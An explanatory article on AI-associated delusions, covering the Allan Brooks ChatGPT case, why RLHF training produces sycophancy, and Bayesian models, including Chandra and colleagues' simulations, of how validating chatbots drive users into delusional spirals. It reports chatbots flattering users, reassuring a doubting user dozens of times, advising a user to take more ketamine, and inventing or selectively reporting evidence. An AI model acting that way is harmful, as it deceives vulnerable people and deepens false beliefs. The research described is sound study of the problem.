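# How Agreement from AI Chatbots Changes the Beliefs of People Prone to Delusion: Bayesian and Predictive-Processing Models

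## Delusion, proneness to delusion and chatbots that agree

An AI-associated delusion is a delusion that begins or grows during sustained conversation with a chatbot, a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answers typed messages in fluent prose. Newspapers usually call it "AI psychosis". Reports of such cases multiplied in 2025, and psychiatrists and AI researchers most often attribute them to chatbots' tendency to agree with users. Researchers have since built mathematical models of how that agreement could turn a passing idea into a firm false belief. The models draw on Bayesian statistics, which sets out how evidence ought to change a belief, and predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly compares the input it expects with the input it receives.

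One case is unusually well documented because the man involved handed over his entire chat history. Reporters for The New York Times analyzed the transcript, which is more than 3,000 pages long, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* is the syndicated text of their account. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from outside Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about the number pi in May 2025, after watching a video with his eight-year-old son. When he remarked that current methods seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called the thought "incredibly insightful". Over the next three weeks and some 300 hours of conversation, Brooks came to believe that he had founded a new mathematics in which numbers change over time, that it could break the encryption protecting the world's payments, and that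 he had to warn the authorities. He had doubts during this time. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how Brooks's older brother told him to snap out of it. Brooks relayed this to ChatGPT, which replied with a long message that included a section on why he was not having delusions of grandeur. He also consulted Google's Gemini. When he first asked it leading questions, it answered that if the theory were viable, his mind would be almost without precedent in human history. On May 24 he asked again in neutral, hypothetical terms, and Gemini put the odds of such a discovery at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's messages into the other, and by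 the end he no longer believed in the discovery.

Although a second chatbot helped Brooks, the problem was not unique to ChatGPT. When Times reporters later gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation, both responded much as ChatGPT had, confirming the breakthroughs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's own safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that they found unwavering agreement with Brooks in 86 percent of the messages and flattery about how unique he was in 91 percent. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, quotes Adler's complaint that OpenAI had classifiers (programs that label text automatically) that could detect the over-validation but had not connected their signal to the rest of its safety system.

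How much this kind of agreement should raise a person's confidence depends on its value as evidence, which is the same for everyone who starts from the same information. How much it actually raises confidence is a question about people, particularly those who already tend to believe extraordinary things.

### Delusion and proneness to delusion

A delusion is a belief that a person holds with great conviction despite strong contrary evidence and that their culture does not share. This definition follows the two standard diagnostic manuals, which *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares. The American DSM-5-TR stresses that the belief stays fixed despite conflicting evidence, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds the point about culture. A belief counts as a delusion because of how it responds to evidence, not just because it is false. People hold many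 false beliefs that they would drop if someone showed them contrary evidence. This is one reason theories of evidence are useful here.

Brooks is a borderline case. He held his belief despite his brother's alarm and the silence of nearly all the experts he wrote to, then gave it up in an afternoon. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. They may disagree less than it seems, because Vasan read a transcript while the therapist met Brooks some weeks after he had recovered.

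Milder beliefs that resemble delusions occur throughout the general population. Researchers usually measure them with the Peters Delusions Inventory, a questionnaire that the psychologist Emmanuelle Peters and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Its short form has 21 questions, such as whether you ever feel that people are dropping hints about you, or that you are destined to be someone very important. For each "yes", the person rates from one to five how distressing the idea is, how often it comes to mind, and how firmly they believe it. Peters and colleagues found that the scores of healthy adults and psychotic inpatients overlapped considerably, with about one in ten healthy adults scoring above the patients' average. Ratings of distress, preoccupation and conviction distinguished the groups better than the presence of odd ideas did. Brooks told ChatGPT that he had always felt destined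 for something greater, but many people who never become ill would say the same.

"Delusion-prone" covers people who score high on measures like this one and people at raised risk of psychosis, whether or not they have a diagnosis. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Ragy Girgis explains that in the second group, the early or prodromal phase typically brings attenuated delusions, which are held without the full conviction of a psychotic illness. Agreement matters most at this stage because the person can still become more or less convinced, whereas someone already certain cannot become more so.

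### "AI psychosis" and AI-associated delusion

In August 2023, before anyone had verified a case, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, he pointed to the strain of talking with something that seems alive but that one knows is a machine, and thought the danger was greatest when the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. His examples were imaginary (a foreign intelligence agency spying through the chatbot, a plan to save the planet devised with its help). Østergaard (2025), in *Chatbots and delusions*, concedes that the concern was speculation at the time. He now attributes the danger mostly to confirmation. The user offers a slightly improbable thought, the chatbot supports it, the user returns with a bolder version,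 and this repeats until the thoughts lose touch with reality. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him as "quite certain" that the relationship is causal, though he adds that his personal opinion is uninteresting until someone tests the hypothesis.

By then the press had settled on the term "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. The psychiatrist John Torous regards it as a media label that lumps together several phenomena, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ai psychosis* (2026). He and two colleagues have proposed a typology that sorts the cases by the role AI plays in the delusion: catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object. These distinctions matter for any theory built on agreement, because agreement may play no part in some cases. For example, a man who believes that a chatbot company is watching him has made AI the object of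 his delusion, but he may have reached that belief without a chatbot ever agreeing with him.

Many clinicians prefer the term "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis", and Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) use it in *Delusions by design?*. Psychosis ordinarily means a wider loss of contact with reality, with hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that the cases Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London examined involved clear delusions without these other symptoms. Au Yeung and colleagues note an occasional hallucination in accounts of people who had also gone short of sleep. The word "associated" is also a deliberate hedge, meaning that the chatbot use and the delusion occurred together but not that one caused the other. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions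 or “AI Psychosis”*, use the popular name only as a description and make no causal claim.

Au Yeung and colleagues, who weigh the arguments for and against a formal diagnosis, think one might prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbots and give researchers common criteria for counting cases. But existing diagnoses may already allow for chatbot use as a trigger, as they do for other stresses, and a new syndrome based largely on news stories could become established before anyone knows whether it is a single condition. How often such delusions occur, and in whom, remains uncertain.

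### Why chatbots agree

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate the user whether or not the user is right. It can arise from training without developers programming it in. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then adjust it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's candidate answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that raters tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, as well as accurate ones, even when the matching answers are wrong. The training therefore teaches the language model to produce such answers.

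The same thing can happen when the ratings come from ordinary users instead of hired raters. In April 2025, shortly before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that users complained, and the company withdrew it within days. In its review, OpenAI partly blamed an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the Brooks transcript for the Times, said that users like hearing that they are great, so it is easy to go too far in that direction.

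Measured rates of sycophancy depend on what is counted. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark of mathematical and medical questions, measured how often models abandon a correct answer for a user's wrong one. Au Yeung and colleagues give the rate as 14.66 percent. The test is narrow because every question has a known answer and the user openly pushes back. Much of what people discuss with chatbots has no known answer, so the natural comparison is with what another person would have replied. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that popular models validated users 50 percent more than humans did, including when the user described something potentially harmful. Developers have worked on the problem since those models came out, and OpenAI named reduced sycophancy as one aim of GPT-5 in August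 2025. A year later, Au Yeung and colleagues still found sycophancy in new releases from the leading companies.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

To ask how much agreement should move someone, one needs a measure of how much any piece of evidence should move anyone. Bayes' rule supplies it. The simplest version uses odds, the probability that a belief is true divided by the probability that it is false:

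posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the belief is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false.

Suppose your neighbors are away most weekends, so the odds that they are home on a given Saturday evening are 1 to 3, a probability of 25 percent. You notice that their front window is lit. It is lit 90 percent of the time when they are home and about 15 percent of the time when they are away, because they sometimes leave the lamp on. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.15, or 6. Multiplying the prior odds by 6 gives 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 percent. If the neighbors buy a timer that turns the lamp on every evening, the window will be lit whether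 or not they are home. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so seeing the light leaves the odds at 1 to 3.

A sycophantic chatbot resembles the lamp on the timer because it tends to praise an idea whether or not the idea is right. However strong ChatGPT's praise was, it supported Brooks's mathematics only to the extent that the praise was more likely if the mathematics worked than if it did not. Brooks knew nothing about sycophancy and had found ChatGPT reliable for years on recipes and his dog's diet, so he had some reason to think its agreement was evidence.

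Even weak evidence adds up if someone keeps asking and treats each answer as independent, because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Suppose Brooks had started at odds of one in a million and treated each of 50 reassurances as independent evidence with a ratio of only 1.5. He would have ended at odds of more than 600 to 1 in favor. But the answers were not independent, because they all came from the same model, which had the earlier conversation as input for most of them. Experiments would need to test whether people make this mistake and whether those prone to delusion make it more. According to Dolan's summary, Østergaard has linked the chatbot cases to Bayesian accounts of psychosis in which people give too much weight to evidence that confirms a belief and too little to evidence against it.

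A computational model of belief makes assumptions like these explicit. The modeler specifies what the simulated person believes at the start, how the chatbot chooses its replies, and how the person updates on each one, then works out or simulates what follows. Such a model can prove that a mechanism is enough to produce a delusional spiral, a conversation in which confidence in a false belief keeps rising. It can also show that a proposed remedy would fail even under favorable assumptions, which is hard to see by intuition. But it cannot show that the mechanism was at work in Brooks's case. His confidence might have climbed because he overrated ChatGPT's reliability, because he initially thought his chances were better than one in a million, because he discounted his brother's warning, or because he was barely eating or sleeping. A modeler could adjust any of these factors to produce much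 the same rise in confidence. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to measure what real people believed beforehand, how far they trusted the source, and how much each reply changed their beliefs.

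## When agreement counts as evidence

When the evidence is an adviser's agreement, the likelihood ratio measures how much that agreement is worth (the vertical bar means "given that"):

strength of agreement = P(adviser agrees | idea true) / P(adviser agrees | idea false)

An idea with a 5 percent chance of being right has odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a strict adviser endorses 90 percent of true ideas and 10 percent of false ones. This adviser is 9 times as likely to endorse a true idea as a false one, so a yes raises the odds to 9 to 19, a probability of 32 percent. A generous adviser who endorses 95 percent of true ideas and 90 percent of false ones is only about 1.06 times as likely to endorse a true idea as a false one, so a yes raises the probability from 5 percent to 5.3 percent.

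The generous adviser says yes to more of the true ideas than the strict one does, but that yes is nearly worthless as evidence because false ideas get it almost as often. Someone who mistakes the generous adviser for the strict one will raise their confidence in an idea to 32 percent on hearing a yes, when it should have stayed near 5, even if they do the arithmetic correctly. The generous adviser's rare no is more informative than the yes, since it is twice as likely for a false idea (10 percent) as for a true one (5 percent).

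The mistake is easy to make because people mostly see how an adviser responds to true ideas. When a person asks about sensible things, both advisers nearly always agree, and they are nearly always right to. The person could tell the advisers apart only by bringing some bad ideas and later finding out that they were bad. Allan Brooks's years of asking ChatGPT about recipes would have taught him little about how it responds to a mistaken theory of numbers.

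Makers of medical tests collect the missing information on purpose. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) gives the example of a new pregnancy test. The maker tries it on women who are pregnant and women who are not, and so learns both rates needed for the ratio: how often the test is positive in each group.

Without such a trial, people have to estimate the ratio and may get it wrong. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) reports simulations of reasoners who are ideal except for such errors. The errors often do little harm, because beliefs still converge on the truth if the reasoner knows which way each piece of evidence points and the pieces are independent. But unlike a flatterer, the simulated sources in the 2024 paper are as good at rejecting false claims as at confirming true ones. Suppose the generous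 adviser judges a false idea afresh ten times and gives the expected nine yeses and one no. A listener who mistakes this adviser for the strict one multiplies the odds by 9 nine times and divides by 9 once, which raises them about 43 million times. With the correct ratios, the same ten answers lower the odds slightly.

### Several endorsements of one judgment

If three strict advisers each judge the 5 percent idea independently and endorse it, their ratios multiply to 729 and the probability rises to about 97 percent. But if two of them are only repeating the third, they would have endorsed the idea whether or not it was true. The listener's belief should then stay at 32 percent, because raising it to 97 percent would count one judgment three times.

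*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines a source as independent if its report depends on the matter it reports on and is unaffected by what other sources report. Sources can be partly independent. Suppose each of the two later advisers has an even chance of copying the first and otherwise judges the idea independently. Each later yes then multiplies the odds that the idea is true by about 1.7 instead of 9, and the three yeses together raise its probability to about 59 percent.

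Endorsements that involve chatbots often have a common origin. Three answers from one model obviously do, and a friend's agreement does too if the friend has read only the chatbot's summary of the theory. The confirmations that Times reporters got from Gemini and Claude were weaker support than two independent verdicts would have been, because both models were responding to text in which ChatGPT had already endorsed the breakthroughs. Brooks's own neutral question to Gemini was much closer to an independent check.

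People do not reliably make this distinction. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement came from a single primary source as when it came from several independent ones. The error does shrink when the independence is made plain. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers spelled out that the sources had used different methods. Participants then found true consensus more convincing than false consensus. This suggests that people can use information about independence but seldom look for it themselves. (Some theories of psychosis place a similar double counting inside the brain.)

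### Belief and trust change together

In these examples the adviser's habits were fixed and known. Usually people have to guess them, partly from the reply they are trying to weigh. A message you did not expect makes you doubt its source. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text asking for money. If a family member sends it, you may worry about what has happened to them, but if it comes from an acquaintance, you may suspect a scam.

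Suppose a user is 80 percent sure of an idea and asks a source they know nothing about. The source may be reliable, endorsing 90 percent of true ideas and 10 percent of false ones, or random, endorsing half of each. The user considers the two equally likely. Since the idea may also be true or false, there are four possible situations. The weight of each after the reply is its initial probability multiplied by the chance of getting that reply in that situation.

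| Idea | Source | Initial probability | Chance of agreement | Weight after agreement | Weight after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Reliable | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| False | Reliable | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| True | Random | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False | Random | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

After agreement, the weights add up to 0.62, and the rows with a reliable source account for 0.37 of that. Trust in the source rises from 50 percent to about 60, and belief in the idea rises from 80 percent to 90. After disagreement, trust falls to about 34 percent and belief to 63. The disagreement still counts against the idea, but the user also concludes that the source is probably unreliable.

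If the user puts the idea to two such sources and one agrees while the other disagrees, the replies cancel out and belief stays at 80 percent. But the user's trust in the sources changes, ending at about 55 percent for the one that agreed and 26 percent for the one that disagreed. If the two then disagree about a new question on which the user has no opinion, the user moves to about 62 percent in favor of the answer from the source that agreed earlier. A second user who had been 80 percent sure that the original idea was false would move just as far toward the other source's answer, though both users heard the same replies and made no logical error. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes how, when this cycle repeats, a learner may come to find only the sources that support their favored body of evidence credible.

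This calculation is a softened version of a model that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare it with a later one by Erik Olsson. For Bovens and Hartmann a reliable source is never wrong, and an unreliable source endorses a claim with some fixed probability *a*, whatever the truth. If *h* is the listener's belief in the claim and *r* is their trust in the source, then after an endorsement

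new trust = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

A yes raises the listener's trust in the source exactly when *h*, the listener's probability for the claim, is greater than *a*, the probability that an unreliable source would say yes. Bovens and Hartmann usually set *a* at one half, so a yes to any claim the listener thinks more likely than not will raise trust. If an unreliable source would say yes 95 percent of the time, the listener must be more than 95 percent sure of the claim before a yes raises trust.

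The effect of agreement therefore depends heavily on what the user thinks a bad source is like. If the user who is 80 percent sure imagines a bad source as a flatterer that says yes to 95 percent of all ideas, rather than one that answers at random, agreement lowers trust from 50 percent to 44, because a flatterer is even more likely to agree than a reliable source is. Disagreement raises trust to 84 percent and lowers belief in the idea to 39. Firm believers who are on guard against incompetence but have not thought of flattery come to trust flatterers.

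*The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) allows for this possibility by separating a source's expertise from its bias. Its example is a politician who has defended one disastrous policy of their party after another. A model that tracks only reliability predicts that the politician will also be wrong about a successful party policy, and so will criticize it, whereas people familiar with politicians expect praise. In Young and de-Wit's model, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert answers at random, and a fully biased source supports its own side whatever the facts. A yes-man is a fully biased source whose side is always the user's.

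To test the model, Young and de‐Wit showed 145 British participants short dialogues in which a character named James tells Anne what some source thinks of a new government policy. The participants estimated what Anne should now believe. In every condition, their average answer was within about 10 percentage points of the model's prediction. The dialogues told participants about the source's bias (a typical source was "a construction worker who normally always supports the Government party"). People can evidently discount a biased source when they have this information, but Brooks had no such description of ChatGPT.

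*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) also provides direct evidence that people judge sources by what they say. In the study, 131 people rated a source's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after it made a claim. For example, a clinical nurse specialist recommended either plenty of drinks (expected) or valium (unexpected) for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the ratings by about half a point, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.1 points. In a replication with 79 people, the rise was about the same size, but the fall was too small to tell whether it was real. In these ratings, the gain in trust from saying what people already think is therefore modest, but better established than the loss from saying something unexpected.

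A further experiment in the same paper, with 416 participants, did not mention reliability. Participants who first heard a source say something expected rated its next, unrelated claim 0.64 points more convincing than those who first heard it say something unexpected. Their view of the source on one topic thus affected how they judged it on another. But most of the gap came from lower ratings after an unexpected claim. These were 0.56 points below the ratings of participants who heard no first claim, although even that difference was not conclusive. An expected claim raised ratings by only 0.09 points, too little to show that it increased trust in the source.

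Unlike Bovens and Hartmann's model, Olsson's allows a source to be worse than random. The listener considers every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong, and someone who distrusts a source enough will treat its denial of a claim as evidence for the claim. Collins and colleagues found signs of this with unpromising sources, such as a drug addict recommending a cough remedy. After the endorsement, people believed the claim less than they had before it. For a person with a delusion, this would mean that objections from a distrusted doctor or relative could strengthen the belief.

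Strictly, a listener who hears several replies should remember them all and recalculate from the original starting point each time. Merdes and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic, and that people presumably update from their current belief and trust instead. This shortcut loses track of how belief and trust are connected, so it gives evidence the wrong weight. Suppose the source that may be reliable or random judges the 80 percent user's belief three separate times and agrees each time. The full calculation raises belief to 96 percent, while the shortcut raises it to 99. After three disagreements, both methods leave belief at 37 or 38 percent, but trust ends at 54 percent under the full calculation and 29 under the shortcut. A random source would seldom disagree three times in a row, so the full calculation restores trust in a persistent critic, while a user who updates reply by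 reply continues to distrust the critic. A user can therefore lose trust in a critic after one reply without making an error, but lasting distrust of a consistent critic may well involve one.

### Judging a source by outside checks

One objection to this is that people should judge a source by its record of accuracy, not by whether it agrees with them. Otherwise they trust the source because it shares their belief, then become more confident in the belief because they trust the source. Philosophers have a related debate about how much to revise a belief when someone disagrees with it. Pittard (2017), in *Disagreement, reliability, and resilience*, accepts that estimates of reliability should determine the size of the revision, and thinks the real dispute is over which reasons can legitimately support those estimates.

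Simulations give the objection some support. Merdes and colleagues gave simulated listeners ten reports from one source and compared those who adjusted their trust in it with those who kept it fixed at about two-thirds. When the listeners had no prior knowledge of the claim, adjusting trust made them hardly any more accurate. It also failed to expose a systematic liar, even in Olsson's model, which allows for liars, because a listener who starts with mild trust treats consistent falsehoods as consistent evidence.

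Judging sources by one's own beliefs can also polarize a community. Hahn and colleagues simulated communities of 30 to 90 people who were trying only to be accurate. Everyone began undecided about a claim and received evidence of varying quality. A community counted as split if, after 50 rounds, some members were more than 99.9 percent sure that the claim was true and others were that sure it was false. Communities never split when people kept their trust in sources fixed and did not talk to each other. They sometimes split when people adjusted their trust to fit their beliefs, even without talking, and did so more often when people talked.

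But outside checks are often unavailable. Hahn and colleagues note that a track record requires recurring, observable outcomes. The question of whether Oswald killed Kennedy concerns a single event, and a jury may hear a witness speak about only one case. People can sometimes rely instead on general signs of lying, such as patterns of speech or gaze, if someone has tested those signs against known outcomes. A chatbot has no gaze, and its prose can be just as fluent when it is wrong. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) argues more broadly that people constantly receive partly reliable reports that they cannot verify themselves. They can then judge a report by little except how well it fits what they already believe.

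*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) explains why agreement can be a good guide in those conditions. If you are right 70 percent of the time and your errors are unrelated to your adviser's, you will agree with an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time on 62 percent of questions, and with one who is right 60 percent of the time on only 54 percent. Agreement therefore tracks accuracy, and tracks it better if you give more weight to the questions you felt sure about. In an experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers. They rated the accurate advisers as more competent, and this did not clearly depend on whether they learned the right answers, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance among the 23 people who received no feedback.

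The reasoning fails when the adviser's errors depend on the user's. An adviser that copies the user always agrees, so by this method it looks better than any honest expert. In later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made the advice depend on participants' own first judgments, and participants who received no feedback misjudged the advisers in the way this predicts. A sycophantic chatbot creates the same dependence whenever the user states an opinion before asking for one.

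Some ideas that people develop with chatbots can be checked independently. Brooks, for example, could in principle have had his method for breaking encryption tested to see whether it recovered a hidden message. A sense of special destiny cannot be tested this way, nor can the belief that a stranger's glance carried a private meaning. Even when the truth of an idea cannot be checked, a user can test the chatbot by presenting the idea in one new conversation and its opposite in another. If the chatbot endorses both, it has endorsed at least one false claim, and its agreement on that subject is very weak evidence.

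## An ideal reasoner talking to an agreeable chatbot

In February 2026, Kartik Chandra, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Jonathan Ragan-Kelley and Joshua Tenenbaum published *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, which models a long conversation between a sycophantic chatbot and a user who applies Bayes' rule without error. Their motivating case was Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of starting to use a chatbot for office work in early 2025, he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. According to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, the chatbot kept influencing Torres even after he realized it was flattering him. Chandra and colleagues asked whether better reasoning would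 have protected him, and found that even an ideal Bayesian can spiral into delusion.

### The rules of the conversation

The simulated user is unsure about one yes-or-no fact. The paper's example is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations they are safe, and the user starts at 50 percent. Evidence comes in small items, each pointing toward safety or danger. An item points toward safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

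1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 60 percent sure of danger says "dangerous" 60 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two items of evidence from the world.
3. The chatbot reports one item to the user, truthfully or not.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

In each round, the chatbot uses one of two strategies. The impartial strategy is to pick one of the two items at random and report it truthfully. The validating strategy is to report whatever will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion they have just stated, even if that means inventing an item. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the chatbot uses the validating strategy.

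Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user's confidence in the falsehood passes 99 percent at any point within 100 rounds. That level represents enough confidence to act, for instance by canceling a vaccination appointment. PPC Land reports that the researchers chose the numbers somewhat arbitrarily. Starting the user closer to the truth or setting a stricter threshold makes these spirals less common but leaves the differences between conditions much the same.

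Suppose that in the first round the user happens to say "dangerous" and both of the chatbot's items point toward safety. An impartial chatbot reports one of them. Each item is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are safe as if they are dangerous (3/5 divided by 2/5), so the user's belief in danger falls from 50 percent to 40. A validating chatbot instead invents an item that points toward danger. A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial gives this item the same weight in the other direction, and their belief in danger rises to 60 percent. This makes them more likely to say "dangerous" in the second round, and if the chatbot validates that too, their belief rises to 69 percent.

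Every reply multiplies or divides this user's odds by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of replies for danger and the number for safety matters. If an undecided user gets 11 more replies for danger than for safety, the odds of danger reach about 86 to 1, or just under 99 percent. A lead of 12 raises them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2 percent, which makes the user nearly certain.

### The naive user

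The naive user takes the chatbot to be impartial. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π, from 0 (impartial) to 1 (always validating). With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare, and they occurred because a run of evidence is sometimes misleading by chance. The rate rose with π. It was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached 0.5 at π = 1. Replies from a chatbot that always validates carry no information about vaccines, but the naive user treats them as evidence and becomes certain of whichever view they favor early on, which is false half the time.

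Under the model's rules, when π = 0.5, a user who is less than 60 percent sure of danger will, on average, hear more evidence for safety than for danger. Above 60 percent the balance reverses, because the user says "dangerous" so often that the validating replies outweigh the honest ones. In general, the balance reverses when belief in the falsehood passes 40 percent plus 10 percent divided by π. This threshold is 52.5 percent at π = 0.8 and 90 percent at π = 0.2. If π is below one sixth, the balance never reverses. Users can still spiral, but only through bad luck, which sycophancy makes a little more likely. At π = 0.1, between 2 and 3 percent of conversations in the model spiral catastrophically, compared with about 0.7 percent for an impartial chatbot.

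Where real chatbots fall on this scale depends on how one measures sycophancy. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite the rates of 50 to 70 percent that SycEval found across leading models. But SycEval's rate for abandoned correct answers, 14.66 percent, would fall just below one sixth on the scale. Neither figure measures π, the chance that a reply disregards the evidence altogether.

To test whether false information alone could explain the damage, the researchers simulated a chatbot that invents evidence just as often but at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Random invention also produced catastrophic spirals, but inventing evidence that validated the user's opinion produced significantly more at every value of π above 0.

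The table shows why. It gives the chance that a reply points toward danger, which is the false view, for chatbots that always use a single strategy. The random inventions are assumed to favor each side equally often.

| Chatbot's strategy | User says "dangerous" | User says "safe" | Average for an undecided user | Average for a user 90% sure of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
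| Random invention | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Validating, true items only | 64% | 16% | 40% | 59% |
| Validating, invention allowed | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

For an undecided user, the validating inventor is no more misleading on average than the random one. It becomes more misleading as the user leans toward the falsehood, while the random inventor still misleads 50 percent of the time. With the random inventor, the user's confidence drifts back and forth, and it reaches 99 percent in the falsehood in about 23 percent of 100-round conversations. With the validating inventor, any lean toward the truth or the falsehood tends to grow, and confidence in the falsehood reaches 99 percent in 50 percent of conversations.

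### A chatbot that only tells the truth

Developers have worked hard to stop chatbots from making things up, for example by having them retrieve and cite documents. Chandra and colleagues model the result as a factual sycophant. In its validating rounds, this chatbot must report one of the two items it actually drew, and it picks the one that better supports the user's opinion. If both items contradict the user, it still has to report one of them.

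Over 100 rounds of true evidence, the factual sycophant caused far fewer catastrophic spirals than the chatbots that invented evidence. But the rate still rose with π, and it was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1.

Choosing between two items lets the chatbot tilt the evidence toward what the user says. Each item has a 40 percent chance of pointing to danger, so the chance that at least one of the two does is 64 percent. That is how often the chatbot can report evidence for danger when the user says "dangerous". When the user says "safe", it reports evidence for danger only if both items point that way, which happens 16 percent of the time. For an undecided user the two cases average 40 percent, the same as for an impartial chatbot. But once a naive user is more than about 71 percent sure of danger, a factual chatbot that always validates will report evidence for danger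 more often than evidence for safety. Over the whole conversation, these probabilities lead to a catastrophic spiral about 15 percent of the time.

Every item this chatbot reports is true. The user mistakenly treats each one as a random draw from the evidence, but weighs it correctly given that assumption. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes the same point about a rational person who misjudges how a chatbot chooses its examples.

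### A user who knows about flattery

The other remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues model this with an informed user, who knows exactly how both strategies work but not how often the chatbot uses the validating one (π). This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and, after each reply, revises their estimates of both π and the danger of vaccines.

For example, suppose this user says "dangerous" in the first round and an inventing sycophant agrees. Given what the user knows, the chatbot had an 80 percent chance of agreeing if vaccines are dangerous and a 70 percent chance if they are safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8/7, and the user's belief in danger rises from 50 percent to 53 percent, compared with 60 percent for the naive user. The user's estimate of π also rises, from 50 percent to about 56 percent. A contradiction would have divided the odds of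 danger by 1.5, as much as one from an impartial chatbot, because this chatbot contradicts the user only when it is being impartial. It would also have lowered the estimate of π to 33 percent.

The model's informed users learned on average how sycophantic their chatbot was, and they had far fewer catastrophic spirals than naive users at every value of π. Their graph's scale runs only to 0.015, as PPC Land notes, while the naive users' scale runs to 0.6. But the informed users' rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and it declined from 0.6 onward.

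The decline occurs because the user soon notices when a chatbot validates nearly everything, and then gives its agreement little weight. If the user estimates π at 0.9, agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.02. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to detect because it sometimes disagrees, and each disagreement makes it more credible. After one contradiction, the next agreement multiplies the odds by 1.22, up from 1.14. At π = 1/3, an inventing sycophant backs a false opinion 60 percent of the time, as often as an impartial chatbot would back a true one.

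The user could still tell these two apart by voicing the opposite opinion and seeing whether the chatbot agreed with that too. In the model, this happens by chance, because the user states each opinion with a probability equal to their belief in it. But someone who is 90 percent sure of danger says "safe" in only about one round in ten, so the most useful check becomes rarer as the false belief grows.

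Random invention usually harmed informed users less than sycophancy did, but this was no longer reliably true at π = 0.8 and above. The researchers' explanation is that sycophantic inventions are easy to detect because they follow the user's opinions. Random inventions lack this pattern, and when they are frequent, the user has little genuine evidence to compare them with.

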